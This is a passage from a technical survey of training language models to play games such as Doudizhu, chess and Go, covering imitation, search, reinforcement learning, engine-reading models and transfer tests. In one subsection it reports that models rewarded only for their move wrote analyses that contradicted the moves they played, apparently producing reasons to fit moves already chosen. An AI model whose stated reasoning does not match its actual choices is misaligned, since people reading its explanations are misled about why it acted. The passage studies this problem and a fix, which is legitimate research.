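| Uno | random | 0.00 to 0.12 | 0.16 to 0.22 | 0.11 to 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Gin rummy | random | −0.53 to −0.36 | 0.20 to 0.21 | 0.18 to 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Leduc Hold'em | random | 0.52 to 0.63 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 0.88 |
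| Limit Hold'em | random | −0.04 to 1.05 | 2.84 to 3.02 | 2.66 to 2.89 | 1.13 |
| No-limit Hold'em | random | −2.10 to 1.25 | 4.92 to 7.75 | 4.86 to 6.02 | 3.21 |

Training on expert games greatly improved the models' play at the three hardest games. In mahjong, finishing first earns 3 points and finishing last earns 0, so four equal players would average 1.5. The models trained only on mahjong averaged close to 1.5 against Mortal, a strong mahjong program. Each model played 50 games, so the standard error of its average is about 0.16.

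One model could also play all eight games, though its general abilities declined somewhat. Mixed training even improved its Doudizhu play, although the mixed set had only 700,000 Doudizhu examples, probably because GuanDan has similar rules. After training on GuanDan alone, the three models won 29% to 46% of their Doudizhu games, but models trained only on Doudizhu won at most 1% of GuanDan rounds.

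Gin rummy shows how a weak teacher limits the models trained on its games. The trained models scored about 0.2, half as much as GPT-4o, which had no special training. GPT-4o played only 100 games, so luck may account for part of its lead.

DouZero produced the Doudizhu training games by playing against the same rule-based program that served as the test opponent, so a model that wins 88% of its games may have learned habits that work against this program in particular. Wang, Bie and colleagues didn't test their models against DouZero, so their win rates can't be compared with Mastermind's 41%.

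Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on the Doudizhu examples took 11 hours on eight data-centre processors, compared with the 30 days that the researchers cite for DouZero's training on four much older graphics cards. The 11 hours exclude DouZero's training, which had to come first because the fine-tuned model learned by copying DouZero.

### Why the larger model was the worse farmer

When models were trained only on Doudizhu, performance rose with size from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and then fell. The 14-billion version of Qwen2.5 won 71.4% of its games, compared with 80.6% for the 7-billion version. The larger model did slightly better as landlord (85.8% against 82.8%) but much worse as farmer (57.0% against 78.4%). Each figure comes from 500 games, so the difference as farmer is far too large to be due to chance.

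Wang, Bie and colleagues suspect that their filter let bad moves into the training data. To get examples of good play, they kept only the winning side's moves. When the farmers win, this keeps both farmers' moves, although one of them may have played badly and won only because of the other. The landlord plays alone, so the moves from landlord wins are more reliable examples of good play.

The filter explains why farmers in general learned less well, but the 7-billion-parameter model learned the role adequately from the same data. Perhaps the larger model copied the bad plays more faithfully. However, the filter can't be the whole explanation, because the mixed training used games filtered the same way, and there the larger models did better at Doudizhu. The single-game training may have happened to favour the landlord role, as it did with GLM4-9B, whose farmers were also weak.

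A better filter would use DouZero's estimate of how good each play is. The researchers could then keep good plays from lost games and discard poor plays from games that the partner won.

### Stronger Doudizhu teachers

Wang, Bie and colleagues chose DouZero as the strongest publicly available Doudizhu program, but other programs have beaten it. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), several programs played the same deals in both roles. The older program PerfectDou beat DouZero by 0.142 points a game, and the new program Ataraxos beat it by 0.350 with search and 0.286 without. In *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program trained for about 55 hours on four graphics cards also beat DouZero by 0.286.

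None of these is a language model. They matter because a landlord can do better than DouZero's 43% against itself, and because anyone repeating the Mastermind experiment could now use a better teacher.

### Common faults in expert-game data

A large data set can come from few games. Mastermind's Go evaluations contain 138,693 examples from only 36 game records. For Doudizhu, 1,500 records produced 1.7 million examples, more than 1,100 each, although a game has about 37 plays. Examples from one record are very similar, so if a researcher splits them at random, the test set will contain near-copies of training examples and measured agreement will be too high. Wang, Li and colleagues describe their test situations as unseen but do not say that they held out whole games. The visual diffusion study avoids this problem by keeping each game and board position in only one of its training, validation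 and test sets.

Expert games rarely contain the situations that weaker players get into. A model may play like an expert for ten moves, make a mistake and then face a position unlike any in its training data. Adding games by weaker players, as Mastermind did, reduces the problem, provided that the answers the model learns from still come from a strong engine.

| Fault | How it shows | A check |
|---|---|---|
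| Prompt contains hidden cards | The model wins guesses that nobody could win reliably | Replay the same deals with only the pool of unseen cards |
| Test positions from the training games | Agreement drops on new games | Hold out whole games |
| Only winners' moves | One role, or weak hands, go much worse | Score each role separately |
| Weak teacher | Different models stop at the same score | Compare with an untrained model and a stronger engine |
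| One opponent throughout | The win rate falls against anyone else | Test against programs absent from the data |
| Only expert positions | Good agreement, then collapse after the first mistake | Compare agreement with results in full games |
| Many decided positions | Small average error in win chance, poor judgement of close games | Score close positions separately |
| Template explanations | Good moves with wrong reasons | Change one stone or card and see whether the answer changes |

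Positions that are already nearly won or lost can make up much of a data set. In Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning examples, 45.2% of the win chances were below 1% or above 99%. After fine-tuning, the model's estimates clustered at the same extremes, and in most comparisons it gave both moves win chances on the same side of 50%.

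## Training with search, reinforcement learning and engine networks

A model trained only to copy expert moves gets no feedback on its own moves. Researchers have tried three ways to improve on imitation: letting the model look ahead before it moves, rewarding it for moves that an engine rates highly, and connecting it to the neural network inside an engine.

### Search guided by a language model

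In 2024 Schultz and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model to play chess, Chess960, Connect Four and Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The model has 2.7 billion parameters and uses the architecture of Google's Gemini models, but it learned only from game positions and engine evaluations written as text.

Given a position, the model lists legal moves with the chance of winning after each one, then names the best move. It can also write out the position that a move leads to. In chess, the winning chances in the training data come from Stockfish and are sorted into 64 bands. For each move, the model spreads its probability over all the bands. Choosing moves by the average over the bands gave a rating of 2923, compared with 2875 for choosing by the most probable band. In a nearly level position, a draw may be the most probable result of ten moves,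 and only the average shows which of them also has some chance of winning. Naming the best move separately helps in won positions, where many moves have a winning chance near 100% and a player who looks only at that number may never checkmate.

External search is AlphaZero's tree search with the language model in place of both AlphaZero's network and the program that knows the rules:

1. The model lists the moves in the current position with their winning chances. The best few get most of the starting probability, and every legal move gets a small share, so the search can still discover a move that the model underrated.
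2. The search follows one line of play, choosing moves as AlphaZero does.
3. At the end of the line, the model writes out the new position, its legal moves and their winning chances. The highest of these becomes the value of the position.
4. The search carries that value back along the line, updates its estimate of each move and starts again.

If the model writes something unreadable, the search gives that position a value of minus infinity and avoids it.

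| Chess player | Simulations per move | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Model without search | 0 | 2923 |
| Model with search | 100 | 2988 |
| Model with search | 500 | 3131 |
| Model with search | 2,000 | 3209 |
| Stockfish, strongest setting, two seconds per move | – | 3474 |

The ratings depend on Stockfish's published ratings at blitz speed. The versions with search are too slow for blitz, and Schultz and colleagues warn that their estimates are therefore inaccurate. The gain from search is more trustworthy than the ratings themselves, because all the versions played in the same tournament.

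In internal search, the model searches within a single answer. The researchers wrote out minimax trees as text and trained the model to produce them. Each tree contained the moves in the current position, the positions after the best few, the replies there, and the values carried back to the start. In one example, the model first preferred a move to d6, then looked one ply further along its top three moves and switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. The model played better with larger trees, but the researchers stopped these games once one side led by 1,200 centipawns, because the model sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly in won positions.

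Training on written-out search doesn't always help. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) tested several kinds of chess training text on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Training on descriptions of Stockfish's search in full sentences made the model play worse. Most of that text is stock phrases. A small test model learned to predict 71% of its tokens with near certainty, compared with 24% for bare sequences of best moves. The trees in DeepMind's work consist almost entirely of positions, moves and values, so each token contained more information about chess.

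DeepMind's model also chose legal moves 99.6% of the time on randomly generated positions that never occur in normal play, a much higher share than GPT-5 managed on the random boards of Pleiss and colleagues. But it can't hold a conversation or explain a move, and it needed an engine to label its training data.

### An engine's judgement as the reward

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer and training scores the result. Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a variant. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer gets an advantage:

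advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If a weak model gets every attempt at a question wrong and wrong answers always earn 0, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

*Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* compared two rewards on 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles. The sparse reward was 1 for the puzzle's solution and 0 for anything else. The dense reward was the chance of winning after the move, estimated by a 270-million-parameter chess network trained on 15 billion Stockfish evaluations. If the solution leaves an 80% chance of winning and two other moves leave 75% and 10%, the sparse rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and the dense ones are 0.80, 0.75 and 0.10.

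The dense reward usually worked better, and the sparse one failed completely for two of the three models. But every model stopped improving after reaching 25% to 30% of puzzles solved, far below the 66.5% that models rated 1800 achieve. Training two of them beforehand on 1,000 analyses by OpenAI's o3 made their reasoning more thorough but did not raise this limit.

The study's explanation is that the models lacked chess knowledge. Before training, none of them could write down the position in FEN notation after one to five given moves, and the instruction-tuned versions chose the better of two moves only 52% to 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The first test is strict, since a single wrong character counts as a failure, but the second suggests that the models did know little about chess.

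Later results cast doubt on how general that ceiling is. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 50,000 puzzles, using the same network for the reward. The models found the best move in 51% and 54% of positions without prior supervised chess training, and adding 10,000 worked examples raised accuracy by at most three percentage points. Both models had already learned to reason at length on other subjects, which the 2025 models had not. The second was a version of Llama 8B, one of the 2025 models. The two papers may count accuracy differently, and the later one used more data, but lack of chess knowledge can't be the whole explanation for the ceiling.

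Reinforcement learning can reduce other errors even when accuracy stops improving. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) trained a chess model that reasons in internal numbers instead of words. Its accuracy also levelled off, but it made fewer illegal moves and stopped falsely claiming checkmate.

### ChessArena's Qwen3-8B

The researchers behind *ChessArena* trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B in three stages. It first learned from about 12,300 chess conversations and exercises, then from about 21,900 analyses by larger models, keeping only those that ended in one of Stockfish's top three moves. Reinforcement learning on 56,000 positions followed, with the reward

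0.1 × (correct format) + 0.3 × (legal move) + 0.6 × (one of Stockfish's top three moves)

where each bracket is 1 or 0. An ordinary legal move in the right format earns 0.4, so the model learns something even from positions it plays badly. When the researchers rewarded only top moves, training collapsed.

| | Original Qwen3-8B | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
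| Rating on *ChessArena*'s scale | 1335 | 1612 | 1776 |
| Legal moves without a list (%) | 9.8 | 66.3 | 87.6 |
| Top-three moves with a list (%) | 13.4 | 23.4 | 40.2 |
| Top-three moves without a list (%) | 2.1 | 13.3 | 20.2 |
| Names the piece on a square (%) | 36.0 | 70.5 | 79.0 |

The final model's rating comes from only 16 games, so the last 164 points could be partly luck. The rise in top-three moves, measured on 1,000 positions, is clearly real, but its size is harder to interpret because the researchers chose the positions partly by how often this same model solved them.

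The trained model stopped improving well below Maia-1100's level, and its rating implies an expected score of about 7% against Maia-1100. Without a list of legal moves, it finds a top-three move little more often than the random player. The researchers suggest that it may still depend on memorisation.

They also tried a continuous reward based on a move's rank, from 0 for the worst legal move to 1 for the best. With that reward, the model found a top-three move only 12.7% of the time, less often than before reinforcement learning. Among 30 legal moves, the fifth best earns 0.86, so the model gains little by finding a better one. This version trained on 10,000 positions instead of 56,000, so the comparison is unfair, but fewer examples alone wouldn't explain why the model got worse. Dense rewards probably work better when they reflect how much a move changes the chance of winning, as in the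 2025 study.

A model that does well on single positions may still play full games poorly. Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained a model that beat OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b on several chess exercises but played poorly in full games against o3. They suspect that their training data contained too few openings.

### Better moves with worse reasons

A model rewarded only for its move can earn the reward even if its written reasoning is false. Kim and colleagues measured the effect by training models to analyse positions in a fixed format. The model lists candidate moves, states what each captures, gives a likely continuation and a chance of winning, and then names the best move. A program can check each of these claims.

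They then applied reinforcement learning in two ways. One rewarded only the move. The other, verifiable process supervision, also rewarded each claim that agreed with the rules or with Stockfish, and gave more weight to the kinds of claim the model still got wrong most often.

| Model and training | Best move found (%) | Average error in winning chance (percentage points) | Final move matches its own analysis (%) |
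|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, supervised only | 21.2 | 31.0 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reward for the move | 53.4 | 45.2 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reward for move and claims | 53.6 | 21.8 | 97.8 |
| Llama 8B, supervised only | 21.5 | 34.6 | 97.8 |
| Llama 8B, reward for the move | 54.1 | 73.2 | 31.2 |
| Llama 8B, reward for move and claims | 54.5 | 28.6 | 98.5 |

After training on the move alone, the Llama model played a move other than the one its own analysis rated highest in more than two thirds of positions. Rewarding the claims as well fixed this without reducing accuracy. However, a winning-chance error of 22 to 29 points is large, so a consistent analysis can still be wrong about who is winning.

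The supervised data also affects whether a model's reasoning matches its moves. Dionisopoulos and colleagues found that a model first trained to answer immediately with the best move improved through reinforcement learning, but its reasoning became less consistent with its moves. A model first trained to write whole lines of best play reached similar strength, and its reasoning stayed mostly consistent. They suggest that the first model had already chosen its move and generated reasons to fit it. Another language model judged the consistency, so this evidence is weaker than Kim and colleagues' automatic checks.

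### Queen: a language model that reads Leela's network

Bhaskar and colleagues built Queen from two existing networks. Leela's BT5 network plays chess at a near-superhuman level without search but can't write. SmolLM3, a general language model with 3 billion parameters, writes well but knows little chess.

Leela's network has 240 million parameters and 15 layers. It represents a position as 64 lists of numbers, one for each square, and every layer revises them. The lists contain much more than the positions of the pieces, including information about legal moves and tactical threats. *Chessformer* (2026) describes the design and reports that it added more than 100 rating points to the Leela engine.

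The researchers connected the two networks with cross-attention, which lets one network use information from another. They inserted 16 new layers into SmolLM3, one before every second existing layer. For each token of text, a new layer computes a query and compares it with a key for each of the 64 squares. The better a square matches, the more of its information the layer adds to SmolLM3's representation of the token. The earlier new layers read from Leela's earlier layers, and the later ones read from its later layers. The new layers' output is multiplied by a factor that starts at zero, so SmolLM3 at first works exactly as before and gradually uses more information from Leela. Only Leela receives the FEN, so SmolLM3's prompt doesn't contain the board.

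At this point the new layers carry no useful information, so the researchers trained them in four stages on questions and correct answers that programs generated.

1. *The current board:* list all the pieces on the g-file. (99.97% correct on new questions)
2. *Moves on the current board:* which pieces can give check to the black king? (98.97%)
3. *A future board:* after the white bishop moves to h4, which pieces stand on the fourth rank? (99.97%)
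4. *Moves on a future board:* after the white pawn moves from e3 to e4, which pieces attack or defend d5? (96.07%)

In the last two stages, a question can involve up to eight moves. Each stage repeats some earlier questions so that the model doesn't forget them. Training changes only the new layers and a set of special tokens for squares and pieces, while Leela and SmolLM3 stay fixed throughout. These tokens avoid the everyday meanings of words such as "bishop".

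The researchers then spent about $650 to have GPT-5.6 Sol explain 15,000 positions at low reasoning effort. They discarded explanations that recommended illegal or bad moves and trained their model on the remaining 8,600 or so. This first playing version was rated 1782.

### Improving the model through its own explanations

Seven rounds of training then raised the rating to 2697. Each round starts from about 400,000 positions and works as follows:

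1. The model explains a position and names three promising moves. If all three are bad, Stockfish's best move replaces the worst.
2. The model explains each of the three positions that follow.
3. If one of those explanations recommends a mistake, the process starts again from that position, up to five times. This leads to positions that the model misjudges but whose follow-ups it understands.
4. A second language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merges the three explanations into one for the original position. It may not add any chess ideas of its own.
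5. Stockfish compares the merged explanation's main line with the model's original one at the first move where they differ. If the new move is illegal or worse, the researchers discard the explanation.
6. The model trains on the remaining explanations, between 150,000 and 285,000 per round.

The merging step applies the minimax rule to written explanations. Suppose the explanations rate the three new positions −2.25, +1.03 and +2.68 pawns for the opponent. The best move is the one that leads to −2.25, and the merged explanation gives the reasons the other two are worse. After training, the model can write the merged explanation without first generating the three separate ones. AlphaZero's network learns from its search in the same way.

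Bhaskar and colleagues also built a variant to test whether the method needs a frontier model. Its first explanations came from fixed sentence templates and Stockfish's older, handwritten evaluation function. They ran it for three rounds.

| Version | First explanations from GPT-5.6 Sol | First explanations from templates |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1782 | 2115 |
| Round 1 | 2024 | 2432 |
| Round 2 | 2187 | 2476 |
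| Round 3 | 2346 | 2497 |
| Round 4 | 2539 | – |
| Round 5 | 2434 | – |
| Round 6 | 2559 | – |
| Round 7 (Queen) | 2697 | – |

Each rating comes from 32 games, so the formula for rating errors gives a standard error of about 85 points for the later versions and 120 for the first. The drop in round 5 may therefore be chance, but the total rise of 915 points is about six times its standard error, which is too large to be chance. The variant was ahead at every stage tested, so Queen's strength doesn't come from GPT-5.6 Sol.

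Queen's weakness is its use of chess concepts. GPT-5.6 Sol graded explanations from 1 to 5. Queen tied with Sol on the moves and lines it discussed (3.51 each), but scored 2.76 on concepts such as forks and outposts, compared with Sol's 3.61. Grading its own work may have helped Sol, but Gemini 3.1 Pro also beat Queen on concepts, with 3.30. The gap arises because the loop uses Stockfish to check the moves and final evaluation in each new explanation, but nothing checks the words. A sample explanation in the paper describes a black knight on f8 as "still on its starting square", although Black's knights start on b8 and g8.

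### Whose skill does Queen's rating measure?

Leela plays far better than any language model without an engine, so Queen might just be repeating Leela's move and adding an explanation afterwards. Bhaskar and colleagues tested this on positions with at least five nearly equal moves. Queen chose a different move from Leela in 53.8% of them, and in 14.7% its move was outside the top five. They conclude that Queen uses Leela's representations to inform its own choice.

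The test rules out little beyond exact copying. When five moves are about equally good, even a slightly inaccurate copy of Leela would often pick a different move from Leela's. Positions with a single good move would be more informative. If Queen found such moves where Leela missed them, the language model would be contributing chess skill of its own. Queen plays worse overall than the Leela network alone, which is evidence against such a contribution.

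Two ablations show that the model needed both Leela and the questions. In the first, the researchers replaced Leela with a written list of the pieces and their squares, kept the four stages of questions, and tested the model after it had learned from Sol's explanations. It lost all 32 games, for a nominal rating of 514, and its first move avoided a serious mistake in only 9.7% of puzzles, compared with 73.9% for the full model at the same stage. The second version kept Leela but not the questions. It also lost every game, and its first move avoided a serious mistake in 1.3% of puzzles. The language model therefore couldn't use Leela's knowledge until it was trained to read it. Both ablations stopped before the seven rounds, so they don't show how much the rounds could have improved the weaker versions.

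*Exploring Collaboration between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (S I, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents LLAMIA, a system that converts the output of one of Leela's last layers into 32 token-like inputs for a Qwen3 model. As it reasons, the model requests these inputs for the current position or for one it is considering. The researchers trained several 14-billion-parameter versions that differed in what they received from the engine.

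| Input to the model | Matches a human player's move (%) | Ranks puzzles by how interesting people find them (correlation) | Quality of commentary (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No engine | 34 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 32 inputs from a plain board encoder | 39 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Leela's top moves and evaluations as text | 45 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| The same text plus Leela's internal state | 53 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

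The plain board encoder used the same number of extra inputs, so the gain comes from what Leela's state contains. S I and colleagues call the gap between the last two rows the "verbalization debt", the information lost when an engine's knowledge is put into words. Part of that gap may exist because the text listed only the top few moves. A similar system for Go, built on KataGo, matched human players' moves about ten percentage points more often than its text-only counterpart.

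In ordinary play, the model followed the engine's first recommendation 65% of the time. When asked to move like a human of a given strength, it most often (48% of the time) consulted the engine and then chose a different move. In that task, the language model contributes by deciding when the strongest move is not the one such a player would make.

Queen's rating is for a combined system whose chess skill comes mostly from Leela and partly from the use of Stockfish in training, so it does not show that a 3-billion-parameter language model can learn to play like a grandmaster from text.

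### Choosing a method

An engine gives the strongest play. If the player has to be a language model, DeepMind's design is probably the best of these. Without search, its model was level with an earlier DeepMind chess network that Dionisopoulos and colleagues list at 2895 on Lichess, about 200 points above Queen. Search makes the model stronger. Reinforcement learning on top of a general model takes much less computation, about 60 hours on eight data-centre processors for *ChessArena*'s Qwen3-8B, but so far it has produced amateur play.

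Good explanations need correct moves and true statements about them. Queen supplies correct moves more reliably than any general-purpose model, but systems built on it should also verify the statements automatically, as Kim and colleagues do for captures, checks, checkmates, continuations and winning chances. Programs could also test some concepts, such as whether a piece attacks two others, but a claim that one side has the easier game is much harder to verify.

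A test measures the language model itself only if the model doesn't use an engine during play, though an engine may still score the moves or supply the reward. Testing a model without extra training shows what it can do now. Finding out what it could be taught requires training it and reporting its scores before training, after supervised training and after reinforcement learning, so that readers can see how much of the improvement came from copying. The tests should include full games, as well as kinds of positions that weren't in the training data.

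## Testing whether game training improves other abilities

A model trained to copy DouZero's games gets better at Doudizhu. Many researchers hope for transfer, meaning that the model also improves at other games, mathematics or reasoning in general. Training on one thing can instead make a model worse at others, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

### What a transfer test needs

The basic test compares the same model before and after game training, with the same prompts and settings, on tasks that don't resemble the game. The score before training will be too low if the model gives correct answers in a format the marking software can't read. Any training that fixes the format will then raise the score, even if it doesn't improve the abilities being tested.

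The test also needs a control, a second copy of the model that gets the same amount of training on something else. If a model trained on mathematics problems improves just as much, the gain is not specific to the game. *GlyphBench* (2026), a set of games for reinforcement learning, compares a model trained on its games with one trained on mathematics and one trained on code.

Finally, the test needs enough questions. When accuracy is near 50%, it needs about 800 for a gain of five percentage points to be twice its standard error. With 30 questions, the standard error of the gain is 13 points. The true standard error is often somewhat smaller, because both versions of the model answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong, but readers can rarely work out how much smaller from published totals.

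### From one card game to another

Wang, Bie and colleagues trained three models on eight card games. They also tested each model trained on a single game on the other seven. The table gives some of the scores before and after training. Doudizhu and GuanDan scores are win percentages, and poker scores are in points.

| Trained on | Tested at | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
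| GuanDan | Doudizhu | 8.7 → 29.4 | 15.5 → 46.3 | 13.1 → 44.7 |
| Doudizhu | GuanDan | 0 → 1.0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1.0 |
| Gin rummy | Doudizhu | 8.7 → 3.9 | 15.5 → 7.3 | 13.1 → 7.5 |
| Leduc Hold'em | Limit Hold'em | 1.05 → 2.56 | −0.04 → 2.47 | 0.85 → 2.41 |
| Leduc Hold'em | No-limit Hold'em | 1.25 → 7.58 | −2.10 → 6.98 | −0.44 → 6.02 |
| No-limit Hold'em | Leduc Hold'em | 0.63 → 1.01 | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.52 → 0.65 |

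Each Doudizhu score comes from 1,000 games, so its standard error is at most 1.6 points, and the gains from GuanDan training are too large to be sampling noise. Familiarity with the prompt format can't fully explain them either, because the GuanDan prompts write the nine of hearts as "H9" and the Doudizhu prompts write any nine as "9".

Training on GuanDan improved play in Doudizhu, but training on Doudizhu did not measurably improve play in GuanDan. This is probably because GuanDan includes most of what a Doudizhu player needs, such as runs, triples and bombs, while Doudizhu lacks GuanDan's wild cards and its rank that changes in value from round to round. The GuanDan test may also be too hard to show a small improvement, since untrained models win almost no rounds.

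Training on one kind of poker improved play at the other two. Llama scored higher at no-limit poker after training on Leduc Hold'em, which has six cards, than after training on no-limit poker itself (6.98 against 4.92). But the opponent in these tests played at random, so a crude habit such as betting often would earn a good score in all three games. The results don't show that a model can transfer subtler skills from one game to another.

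Another pattern in the poker scores supports this suspicion. Of the 15 models trained on a game other than poker, 12 scored exactly 0.637 at Leduc Hold'em. Different models are very unlikely to reach the same average over 1,000 games unless they make the same choices, so these 12 probably followed the same simple rule, such as always calling.

Training on an unrelated game can also do harm. Gin rummy cut all three models' Doudizhu win rates by about half.

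### What the card-game models forgot

Wang, Bie and colleagues then gave seven ordinary tests to two of the models that had learned all eight games. MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge, MATH-500 tests mathematics, HumanEval and LiveCodeBench test programming, GPQA-Diamond tests graduate-level science, and IFEval tests the ability to follow instructions. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 questions from an American school mathematics competition.

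To repair the damage, the researchers trained the models on another 68,000 examples, with 20,000 each from knowledge, mathematics and coding and 8,000 from the games. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before game training, after it, and after this further training.

| Test | Llama: before | games | repair | GLM: before | games | repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 48.0 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 48.0 | 35.1 | 31.8 |
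| MATH-500 | 46.6 | 35.2 | 47.2 | 52.4 | 37.2 | 41.0 |
| HumanEval | 70.7 | 61.0 | 65.2 | 76.2 | 39.6 | 68.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 21.2 | 26.8 | 27.3 | 26.3 | 26.3 | 20.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 20.3 | 17.8 | 13.5 | 18.0 | 13.8 | 16.3 |
| IFEval | 74.7 | 74.3 | 69.0 | 69.1 | 63.4 | 56.0 |

The losses in mathematics are far larger than their standard errors. GLM also lost almost half of its coding score. Llama's loss on HumanEval is less certain, because the test has only 164 problems and the drop of 9.8 points is slightly under two standard errors. Its gain on GPQA-Diamond could easily be due to chance, and its gain on AIME during the repair amounts to one question.

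The repair worked best for mathematics in Llama and for HumanEval in GLM. The models played the card games about as well after the repair as before it. But GLM's knowledge score fell further even though the repair data included knowledge questions, and Llama got worse at LiveCodeBench despite 20,000 coding examples. Both models also got worse at following instructions, which the repair data didn't cover. The researchers conclude that a skill missing from the repair data doesn't come back.

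The study had no control for forgetting. Training on three million narrow examples of any kind might have caused similar losses, so the losses observed may have little to do with card games in particular.

### Mastermind on BIG-Bench Hard

Wang, Li and colleagues tested Mastermind-Dou and Mastermind-Go, their models trained on Doudizhu and Go data, on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. They published results for ten subsets, six with gains and four with losses. Most subsets have 250 questions, but the one about a table of penguins has 146 and the one about sarcasm ("snarks") has 178. The last column gives the standard error of the difference between Mastermind-Dou and the original model, calculated from these sizes assuming the two scores are independent. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

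| Subset | LLaMA-2-7B | Mastermind-Dou | Mastermind-Go | Standard error of Dou's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal sequences | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.4 | 3.3 |
| Penguins in a table | 31.5 | 35.6 | 29.5 | 5.5 |
| Snarks | 47.8 | 49.4 | 51.7 | 5.3 |
| Ruin names | 32.8 | 35.6 | 39.2 | 4.2 |
| Hyperbaton | 51.6 | 62.8 | 51.6 | 4.4 |
| Navigate | 53.6 | 56.8 | 60.0 | 4.4 |
| Disambiguation | 46.8 | 32.4 | 44.8 | 4.3 |
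| Date understanding | 60.4 | 22.8 | 57.6 | 4.1 |
| Geometric shapes | 19.2 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Three objects | 55.2 | 41.6 | 51.2 | 4.4 |

Mastermind-Dou's gains on hyperbaton and temporal sequences are each about two and a half standard errors. Its other four gains could be due to chance. All four of its losses are at least three standard errors, and the loss on date understanding is about nine. Its average score over the ten subsets fell from 41.1% to 35.7%, while Mastermind-Go's hardly changed, at 41.4%.

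Even the two larger gains are doubtful. BIG-Bench Hard has 27 subsets, so with two trained models there were 54 chances for a lucky result. Both models improved on temporal sequences, but this is weak confirmation because they were compared with the same "before" score, and one unluckily low score would produce both gains. That score was 12% on four-option questions, where guessing gets 25%, and the trained models still scored only about 20%.

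Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that Doudizhu and Go teach a model to handle long sequences. That explanation doesn't fit hyperbaton well, because its questions only involve choosing which of two sentences has its adjectives in the normal order. The researchers attribute the drops in score to forgetting. But Mastermind-Dou scored zero on geometric shapes, where guessing among about ten options would get some of the 250 questions right. It may instead have stopped giving answers in the expected form.

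### SPIRAL: three small games and no teacher

Both projects used imitation. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead used self-play, in which the only rewards were +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

The researchers chose tic-tac-toe to exercise spatial reasoning, Kuhn poker to exercise probability and Simple Negotiation to exercise strategy. All three games are very small. Kuhn poker has three cards, and each player gets one and may bet one chip. In Simple Negotiation, two players trade resources such as wood and gold, and neither knows how much the other values them.

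Self-play causes a technical problem when one seat has an advantage. The first player wins more often at tic-tac-toe, so a win from that seat is weaker evidence of good play. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average of the results for each game and seat, and training uses the difference:

advantage = result − average result for this game and seat

If the first player averages +0.3, that average is subtracted from its results, so a win counts as 0.7 and a loss as −1.3. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on mathematics tests dropped from 35% to 12%.

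Liu, Yu and colleagues compared the results with those of the original models and of models trained to imitate 25,000 winning games played by the larger Qwen3-32B. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics plus GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
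| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play had the best average for every model, although imitation did better for Llama on two of the mathematics tests. The first three models gained 8 to 10.5 points. They are "base" models, which have learned to continue text but have had little or no training in answering questions. The last two models, which already had such training, gained 1.4 to 2 points.

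Several versions of Qwen3-4B played Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at six games, three of which weren't in the training. The base model won 18.7% on average, the self-play model 59.5%, and an instruction-tuned model that had never trained on the games 57.6%. Ordinary instruction training apparently gave the base model most of the improvement that self-play did.

Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4, almost as far as training on all three games together, even though Kuhn poker has only six possible deals. A model can't learn much mathematics from such a simple game, but it can get a lot of practice at reasoning before it answers.

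Liu, Yu and colleagues think that the games teach reusable patterns. They had GPT-4.1 label 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions, and found that the trained model split problems into cases in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. GPT-4.1's labels indicate which patterns the model used, but they don't show that it learned them from the games or that they caused the higher scores.

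Their comparison of opponents is better evidence. Training collapsed against a player that moved at random, and training against a fixed Gemini model helped less than self-play. By the end, the model was beating that Gemini model 62.5% of the time and was perhaps just exploiting its weaknesses. In self-play, the opponent is a recent copy of the model, so it stays equally strong.

### Stratagem: rewarding the reasoning as well as the result

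A model can win at Kuhn poker with the thought "King beats Queen", which is no use in algebra. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, tried to reward only the kind of reasoning that might transfer. They kept SPIRAL's three games and had GPT-4 score the model's written reasoning in each game. The modified advantage is

advantage × φ + 0.2 × ψ

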